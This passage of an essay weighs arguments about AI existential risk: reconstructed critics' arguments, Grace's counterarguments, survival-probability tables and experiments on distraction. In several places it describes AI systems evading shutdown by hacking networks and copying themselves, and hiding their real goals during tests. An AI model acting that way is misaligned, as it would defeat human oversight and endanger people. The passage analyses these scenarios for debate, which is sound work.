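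The paper doesn't attribute the full argument to any particular critic, so any critic can deny holding one of its premises. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though none of the paper's reasoning depends on that.

They call one of these arguments the Argument from Human Frailty. It grew out of remarks such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey's, who blamed many risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Frailty here covers limited knowledge, carelessness, selfishness and the failings of whole organisations. The argument runs as follows:

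1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way and already have reason to, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. So there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios.

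Swoboda and colleagues find the fourth step the weakest. Having a good reason to work on human failings doesn't justify ignoring everything else. People might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, a regulator can't guard against overconfidence in a safety test without some idea of how a machine might cheat on it.

They also doubt the opening premise. They suggest that several research teams might each behave responsibly and yet produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that the failure to coordinate is itself a human frailty. But by that standard, every harm from any technology is due to human frailty if one traces the decisions far enough back, and the premise becomes true but uninformative. They add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk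 that at least one leading group of experts must be fundamentally wrong.

Ethics scholars still have good reason to argue that better design, use and regulation of AI would reduce many serious risks, and Swoboda and colleagues accept this. That doesn't mean nobody needs to study the other risks.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is the reasoning of the Noema essay in general form. Its shortest version comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mostly from people who misuse AI.) Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the argument like this:

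1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down.
2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

They think the argument fails at every checkpoint after somebody has built the machine. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into military networks, and copy itself widely before people tried to switch it off. The one promising checkpoint is the decision to build it. Using that checkpoint requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and all the competing developers to agree to stop. But developers don't fully understand how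 their models work, some abilities have appeared that nobody predicted, and no laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

Swoboda and colleagues' case against the later checkpoints rests partly on a definition. Following Bostrom, they take a superintelligence to be far better than people in virtually every domain, including persuasion, planning and hacking. Such a machine would be hard to stop. But a real system might be far ahead of people in mathematics and only slightly ahead in deceiving them, and then a working off switch could be enough to stop it. Critics who expect abilities to arrive unevenly can rely on the later checkpoints for longer than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

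The two sides are closer on the decision to build than they seem. The signatories of the pause letter were trying to use a checkpoint, and some laboratory leaders have since called for slower development too. The argument shows that people could prevent disaster, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Hardly any safety advocate denies that people could, since their work would otherwise have little point.

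### Sceptics in the journals

There is more scholarly scepticism than Swoboda and colleagues' "hardly any" suggests. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite two further papers from the journal *Philosophical Studies* in support of sceptical positions. They cite David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* for the doubt that a coherent series of ever more intelligent machines is possible. Swoboda and colleagues cite Thorstad's blog but not this paper. In the other paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent agent must have desires at all. If it needn't have them, the goals premise is much weaker, because instrumental convergence applies only to an agent that wants something.

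All of these papers are by philosophers, and the Noema essay is by AI researchers. The extinction argument has therefore received reasoned answers, but the ethics scholars who dismiss it in public may still seldom give one. Häggström offers only a couple of examples of such dismissals, not a count.

### Who has to prove what

An ethics scholar can reply that safety advocates have the burden of proof because they are making an extraordinary prediction. On this view, until they establish it, she can continue her work without finding a faulty premise in their argument.

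This is a good reply to anyone who says that extinction is likely, because they must show that each premise is probable, not just that nobody has refuted it. It is less effective against Häggström, who claims only that the danger is real enough to take seriously. It doesn't help a critic who calls the danger imaginary, since she is also making a prediction.

Ethics scholars also have their own reason not to rely too heavily on this reply. When a company sells software that screens job applicants, they usually want the company to show that the software is fair before anyone uses it, rather than leave rejected applicants to prove that it is biased. By the same standard, a company that sets out to build a superintelligent machine should have to show that it can control it. A scholar who applies the rule to hiring software but asks the public to prove the danger of superintelligence would need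 to explain the difference. She might say that biased hiring software exists and superintelligence doesn't. That is a fair point about urgency, but the rule is meant to prevent harm before it happens.

### A list of gaps from the safety side

The most thorough public criticism of the extinction argument may come from someone who takes the risk seriously, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers about extinction. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) splits the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. Grace looks for gaps in each claim and describes what the world might look like if a particular gap mattered. Her doubts are useful to both sides because people can compare these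 descriptions with what happens.

Her doubts about the claim that AI will pursue goals start from how loosely people use the word "goal". A utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on some fixed scale, has a reason to control anything that could raise its score. A thermostat also pushes the world towards a goal, but it doesn't seek resources to do so. Useful AI systems might fall somewhere in between. Customers may prefer that, because a ruthless maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would cause trouble for its owner long before it threatened humanity. If systems in between behave differently from maximisers, one might work hard to make Walmart profitable, with forecasts and business plans, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains.

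Another of her scenarios now looks dated. In it, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, like the GPT models of 2022, and have little use for systems that act to achieve a goal. Companies have since deliberately built many AI agents, and some of those agents broke into computer systems in 2026. These developments make the claim about goals more plausible than it was when she wrote, but they don't show that agents are becoming maximisers, which the strongest version of the argument requires.

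Grace also questions whether slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. People already differ in their values, and most would not regard a future shaped by someone else's as a disaster. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a worthless future of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators that learn from many examples almost never do. She accepts that the comparison fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share people's values, because its real goals could then be almost anything. Much of her disagreement with Häggström is about how likely that is. She adds that goals have to reach far into the future to be dangerous. A machine with only near-term goals, like a chess player who just wants to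 win the current game, has little use for a long campaign to gather resources.

She then turns to power, and here she has more objections than anywhere else. Among them are these:

- A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. Most human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be expected to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the brilliant John von Neumann could not shorten it to an afternoon.
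- Many goals don't reward conquest. Grace would like some good romance, and taking over the universe is not the best way to get it. Whether takeover is worth the cost to a machine is a question of quantities that nobody has worked out.
- People using AI tools may stay nearly as capable as AI agents, which would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent.

She doesn't treat these objections as refutations. She notes that AI systems could turn out to be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at cooperating, which would weaken the objection about the Stone Age genius.

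Her last objection should interest ethics scholars most, because many of them study corporate power. Companies pursue goals, they can do things no individual can, and nobody knows how to give them goals that exactly match human values. If the extinction argument were sound as it stands, it would seem to show that companies will destroy humanity too, yet most people consider them a serious problem but not a deadly one. A safety advocate can answer that the people who make up companies can rein them in, and that companies aren't as clever or single-minded as a superintelligence might be. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument must then mention them.

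She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, because enough of these uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction, but she doesn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. An ethics scholar who wanted to reject the argument could borrow much of her list to give the sort of answer Häggström asks for.

### Naming a way to survive

A critic who asks how AI could destroy humanity can always call the answer speculative, so Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity will survive. The two premises of their argument are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues see four main ways for that to happen.

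In a technical plateau, scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But present systems are improving quickly, and millions of machines with ordinary human intelligence might be dangerous enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research, which requires all rival governments and companies to give up a technology that each of them wants. Under alignment, powerful machines exist but do not aim to destroy people, though machines and people are likely to compete for resources and control. Under oversight, machines with dangerous goals exist, but people always detect and disable them in time. However, every safeguard sometimes fails, so small risks add up over the centuries.

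Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of destruction by asking how likely each of four ways of surviving is to work if the ones before it have failed, then multiplying the four chances of failure. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives this and four other illustrative sets of estimates.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Puts most hope in alignment | Puts most hope in a ban | Pessimist |
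|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau works | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau works | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment works | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight works | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any single row differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which differs by less than a factor of three. They regard the strong optimist as overconfident and think the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance of one of the two plateaus, for example, must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

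A sceptic could resist this in several ways. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and someone who gives a technical plateau a 5% chance of lasting that long might give it a 90% chance of lasting the next decade. They also count outcomes other than extinction as destruction, such as a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Their minimum 5% chance of destruction depends on how complete their list of ways to survive is. If there is a fifth way, with an even chance of working when the others fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% drops to about 3.1%. They mention that one could add a row for other ways of surviving, but see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist.

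Even so, the exercise makes vague disagreements much more precise. Mitchell, like Müller and Cannon, relies on alignment, expecting a superintelligent machine to care about human values or to recognise them. Pinker relies on a cultural plateau, since "don't build one" amounts to a ban. Richards and colleagues combine the prospect of a ban with something close to oversight. Many of Grace's gaps are reasons to think that machines won't want to take over, or won't be powerful enough to do it. A critic who calls the risk negligible now has to say which of these she trusts and how much, and if she trusts only one, she must be almost certain of it.

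Ethics scholars who rely on regulation are closest to the cultural plateau, in which a ban stops dangerous AI research. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents offer one of the most plausible routes to such a ban, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They therefore suggest "accident leveraging", which means using an accident to win a ban and holding the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. Ethics scholars have long experience of documenting what went wrong with an AI system and pressing governments to respond. But car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned cars. The bans that did follow past accidents have not lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

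## The objection to arguing from motive and ideology

Safety advocates object most strongly when a critic answers a claim about risk by describing the people who make it. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Nick Bostrom. According to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), Timnit Gebru replied on Twitter that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". Her tweet linked him to an ideology without identifying an error in his reasoning. Bristow and colleagues record other examples that annoy safety researchers, such as ethics scholars calling their concern pseudo-religious or a fetish.

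Gebru and Torres make the full argument in "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Émile Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who came to think longtermism was deeply harmful.

### Seven movements and a line of descent

The acronym stands for seven movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, from which many safety advocates came. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that the two needed a short name because discussing so many long words "can get messy real fast". The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critical essay, defines the other five roughly like this:

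- Transhumanists want people to use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
- Extropians want humanity to settle space and to create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmists hold nearly the same views as extropians.
- Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.

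Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they read the writings of leading figures in the movement, journalists' reports on the money that connects its organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

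Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton began the first in the decades after Darwin, and it declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with traits they valued to have more children and preventing those they called unfit from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to "improve" people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves, because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed it. Gebru and Torres connect the remaining movements to eugenics through those movements' ties to transhumanism.

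They also argue that the seven ideologies share members (Sam Altman and Elon Musk each fit several of the labels) and a religious pattern of thought in which AGI will bring either paradise or doom. They find the old prejudices in the new communities, including a preoccupation with IQ, and point to billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, although many people who work on it don't hold them. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" lets the builders escape responsibility.

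### How much the ancestry proves

The link between eugenics and transhumanism has support outside their paper. Transhumanists usually reply that individuals and families, not the state, would choose enhancements. *Creating a Higher Breed*, a philosophical study, argues that this difference does not break the link. The difference still matters morally, because much of the horror of the older eugenics lay in governments sterilising people against their will.

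The descent from eugenics is much weaker for effective altruists who spend their money on malaria nets. Shared ancestry also proves little by itself. Galton devised correlation and regression, and scholars who measure bias in hiring software routinely use later versions of both without endorsing his views on breeding.

The ideology also does not explain all the harm. The face-classifying software that Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested had a narrow purpose, and unrepresentative data and careless testing were enough to make it discriminatory without any ambition to build AGI.

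Brennan accepts that the acronym has some use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and equality before the law. Learning about transhumanism will help an outsider who has never heard of it understand the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

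Brennan objects that Torres treats a shared background as if it meant shared beliefs, so that anyone who holds one of the seven views seems to hold them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, similarly names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

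Brennan thinks the main dispute is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever their views on future generations. The best support Brennan cites comes from Torres's own writings. Torres has written that if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and has called for slowing or halting innovation. So a person can reject all seven movements and still expect disaster from advanced technology. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on any of the seven either.

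Gebru and Torres have a partial defence here. Their paper is mainly about why people want AGI, and tracing the history of an idea is a reasonable way to explain why people hold it. Such a history can also cast doubt on a goal that engineers have taken for granted. But it cannot show that a rogue AI is impossible, so it is a mistake to cite it for that purpose, as Gebru seemed to do with Bengio.

### A system nobody can test

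Gebru and Torres's other main argument does not depend on anyone's motives. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast AGI with "systems with specific applications", which engineers can evaluate by standard methods. The reasoning goes like this:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers must know what it is for, where people will use it and what counts as a failure.
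2. The builders of AGI want a system that can do any task anywhere.
3. So engineers can't write a set of tests that covers what people should and should not use it for.
4. So nobody can show that such a system is safe, and researchers should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

The study of face-classifying software shows why the opening step is plausible. The software had a fixed task with right and wrong answers, so two researchers could count its mistakes for each group of people. Companies define AGI in very different terms. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. The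 profit figure would not help an engineer write a safety test, and the charter would help very little.

A developer can reply that testers don't need a complete list of uses to look for particular dangers. They can check whether a general model will help someone hack into a bank, or how well it persuades people to act against their interests. These tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe, because the next user may ask for something no tester thought of. The reply therefore leaves most of Gebru and Torres's argument intact, though "nobody can show that it is safe" is a weaker claim than "it is unsafe".

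People are also general-purpose agents, and society accepts them without fully testing them. Employers hire them after an interview and rely on supervision, dismissal and the courts to deal with problems. This works because an employer can stop an employee. Safety advocates doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligent machine, and they expect such a machine to behave well in tests while hiding its real goals. They therefore have even more reason than most people to accept the argument about testing, and could take it as support for a halt longer than the six months the pause letter asked for.

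### The end of Hinton's sentence

Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting an opponent, Geoffrey Hinton, who ranked replacement by machines as a greater danger than bias. Häggström says they made a "malicious cut" of the last 14 words of Hinton's comparison. In the full version, which Häggström takes from Rolling Stone, those words are "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

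Häggström does not print the shortened quotation or describe the passage around it, so readers have only his word for the charge. Cutting the quotation at that point would be a serious fault, because readers would see Hinton's ranking without his statement that bias is urgent, and might think he doesn't care about it.

Häggström's word "malicious" adds a claim about the writer's motive. A writer might cut the sentence there out of hostility, because only the ranking mattered to her point, or because she copied it from someone who had already shortened it. Häggström offers no evidence about which it was, and he is himself attacking someone's motives while complaining about such an attack.

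### When a speaker's interests are evidence

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But a speaker's motives do matter when he asks for trust instead of offering an argument, which is why people are right to discount a salesman's praise of his own car. Anyone can check an argument step by step, and learning who wrote it doesn't change whether the steps are sound. But when a speaker says "I have seen what these systems can do, and I am frightened", the listener must decide how far to trust him.

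Suppose the head of a large laboratory warns that AI might kill everyone and asks for a licensing rule that his smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A listener who thought the danger 10% likely should ask how probable the warning would be if the danger were real, and how probable if it weren't. Say the answers are 90% and 80%, the second being high because the rule would help his firm even if there were no danger. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 9 by 90/80 raises her estimate from 10% to about 11%, so she has learned almost nothing from the warning.

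Now suppose a researcher with no stake in the rule gives the same warning. There is a 60% chance she would do so if the danger were real, but only a 10% chance if it weren't, since a false alarm would gain her nothing and might embarrass her. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is real by six, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 40%. The figures are invented, but they show that the same warning can deserve very different weight depending on the speaker's incentives.

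Even if a critic ignores the laboratory head completely, her estimate only returns to 10%. His interest doesn't justify a lower estimate unless he is more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. A critic who thinks the danger is negligible still needs some other reason for that view.

Hinton is closer to the researcher than to the laboratory head. According to Fortune (2023), he resigned from a high-profile job at Google so that he could share his concerns. He was not protecting an employer, though he may still enjoy the attention, and being independent doesn't make him right.

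He argues from motive himself. Fortune (2026) quotes him on why laboratories race to build ever larger systems. If he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he said, he "would double down and just build a huge computer". This is a fair use of motive, because he is explaining what the laboratories do, not using their greed to refute their claims.

*AGI Hype*, a forum post on how the industry gains when policymakers concentrate on extinction, takes similar care. Its writer says that not everyone who predicts AGI by 2030 is serving their own interests, and recommends listening to academics outside Silicon Valley, whom the writer finds more level-headed. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the worry about extinction. The median estimate of the risk was 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in the one after. Probably too few of the respondents worked at frontier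 laboratories for stock options to account for most of those answers, though a wish to believe that their field matters might account for some.

Interests can also lead people to play down a danger. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he argued in 2023 that existential risk from AI was not real, and a company that sells AI gains when customers believe it is harmless. The listener should treat his reassurance as she treated the laboratory head's alarm, and then examine his reasons.

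### Money, and whom to trust

Ethics scholars have a better argument about origins than the one from eugenics. In *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), written for the *First Monday* issue that included the TESCREAL paper, Burrell and Metcalf argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment.

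Funders who choose the questions can produce a lopsided literature even if every paper in it is honest and correct. A reader who checks every argument could still come away with the wrong impression, because nobody funded the research that would have pointed the other way. If so, the shortage of scholarly papers making the sceptical case on extinction is weaker evidence against that case than it seems. The remedy is to fund the missing research, since discarding the existing alignment papers would not make the picture more accurate.

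Ideology is also relevant to deciding whom to trust with power. Häggström reports Torres's view that even the safety advocates who now want a slowdown are unreliable, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. That is a prediction about how people will act, and their beliefs about humanity's future are evidence for it. Häggström accepts that there are some signs in its favour. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction and raced ahead anyway, and for years safety researchers hardly dared to talk about slowing AI down for fear of sounding like Luddites. But even if Torres's suspicion is correct, it is a reason to keep these people from controlling AI and does not make the technology they warn about any less dangerous.

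### Häggström's psychology of ethics scholars

After arguing that existential risk is real, Häggström asks why ethics scholars still dismiss it. He suggests three psychological causes and admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay.

One is habit. He says that AI ethicists often open their talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films, to show that they will keep to sober subjects. They may mean nothing by it at first, but may come to believe that AI safety is silly after repeating the joke often enough. This could easily be true of some people, but he gives no evidence of how many, and a scholar who had thought hard about the risk and found it negligible might tell the same joke.

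He also offers a political explanation. Many ethics scholars, he writes, see society as a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everyone alike doesn't fit that view. He thinks they relieve the discomfort by accepting weak evidence against the danger. Gebru and Torres argue against his side in much the same way, by identifying an ideology and showing that it makes a certain conclusion attractive.

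Häggström's evidence is thin. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who reports that a small percentage of AI professionals think the world would at least be more fair if AI killed everyone. Those people don't deny the risk, and Häggström doesn't say that they work in ethics. Bristow and colleagues also find the political left divided over uncontrollable AI, which fits poorly with the theory that being on the left makes people dismiss it.

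Häggström does better on the test for motives than his critics might expect. He sets out the case for existential risk before he speculates about anyone's mind, so that case stands even if all his psychology is wrong. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing likewise doesn't depend on their claims about motive and ideology. Häggström's political explanation, if true, would be a reason to give less weight to an ethics scholar's unsupported assurance that there is no danger, but it would not be evidence about the danger itself. As a signatory of the pause letter, he also has a reason to want the subject to matter, but a critic who rejected his premises on those grounds would be making the mistake he accuses others of.

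The remaining cause, unlike the others, lies with the safety community. Many safety advocates, including Häggström, have defended their work by appealing to the interests of people in the distant future. Häggström still thinks this argument is valid, but he suspects it makes ethics scholars think the danger is remote, when his real fear is that people alive today will die within years. He has become less keen to use the argument in public debate.

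## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Warnings of extinction, even sincere ones, could do harm by taking time, money and political attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt. This is the ethics side's main complaint about the safety community, and it predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from August 2022, some experts already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. Safety advocates answer that critics assert this effect without evidence, which was mostly true in the summer of 2023. Researchers have since tested the claim, and their results support the safety side much more on public opinion than on the behaviour of governments and funders.

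### What the critics say happens

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two reasons for its complaint. It argues that the prospect of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to build and control it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both reasons concern who gains power once politicians are frightened, not strictly what the public notices.

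Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, worries more about the harms that get overlooked. She and her co-authors made the case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and the university's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises their paper. She says most people in the technology industry don't need to fear that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole, so they are unlikely to raise the subject. The paper cites a Stanford analysis in which authors from the industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. That lead predates the extinction warnings of 2023, so they can't have caused it. It suggests that the industry's wealth gives it a loud voice on any subject.

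In an essay for Noema, Richards and colleagues explain how talk of extinction could distract from other problems. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can fix on one subject. Richards and colleagues were less worried about AI ethics than about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

### The argument in premises

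The distraction argument is the remaining one of the three that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from interviews and opinion pieces:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
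   - It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this, since it both excited investors and alarmed people who fear extinction. They add that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Their explanation is plausible for private investors, but it doesn't fully answer Nature, whose editors were writing about rivalry between nations. The funding total doesn't show why a government decided to compete.

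Critics of the distraction claim point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside technology executives. They also note that the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing dangers down, which suggests that executives get their influence from money and not from any particular message. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that extinction talk gave technology executives their power. But the list of signatories shows only who agreed with the statement, not whom ministers invited to meetings afterwards.

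Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted to suppress discussion of every harm. But a company could silence its staff and still talk about distant dangers in public. The philosopher David Thorstad suspects that companies talk about such dangers to look responsible. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that steering discussion towards the future would be risky for companies, because a frightened public may demand regulation now.

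The most specific evidence concerns politicians who heard warnings of AI catastrophe and were not captivated by them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised systems might prove just as dangerous. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

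Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the four effects do not establish distraction, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They allow for some conflict. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which someone worried about a machine takeover might consider useless. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling it false.

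### Two models of attention

Much of the dispute depends on whether the total attention people give to AI's dangers is fixed. Häggström describes two possibilities. Safety and ethics may compete for a fixed amount of attention, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other, or alarm about extinction may make people take all of AI's dangers more seriously, which would bring more attention to ethics as well.

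Suppose the pool starts at 100 units, with 20 for safety and 80 for ethics, and a wave of warnings raises safety to 50.

| | Before | Pool stays at 100 | Pool grows to 120 | Pool grows to 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ethics | 80 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Ethics' share | 80% | 50% | 58% | 64% |

Safety has gained 30 units of attention, so ethics gains only if total attention grows by more than 30. In the last column, ethics has more attention than before but a smaller share of the total. An ethics scholar and a safety advocate could therefore both read the figures correctly and still disagree about whether ethics is declining, if the scholar compares shares and the advocate compares totals.

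A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have enlarged the pool to 140 and that ethics would have kept its 80% share, or 112 units. If ethics instead had 90 units after the warnings, it gained 10 but ended up with 22 fewer than it would have had without them. If the warnings themselves enlarged the pool, they may have taken nothing from ethics. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the warnings, and the best way to do that is with an experiment.

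### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*). They conducted three online studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

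Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In the June study, the only one to include all three measures, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones and thought AI less capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both about equally.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, both in February and in June. They did not reliably lower concern about anything else. In February they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this was weaker in June.

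One result favours the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they adjusted for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). In June the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. The June study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas each participant in May rated only one statement of each kind.

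An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Häggström reports that in Friedrich (2023), people exposed to concerns about AI safety then showed greater support for addressing problems in AI ethics. Häggström does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the finding adds only a little to the *PNAS* result.

Talk of extinction may not even compete strongly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They say concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 respondents.

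*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. He called the *PNAS* article a good opportunity to admit that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He doubts that the second kind has happened either, because the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

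### The reply that opinion is not policy

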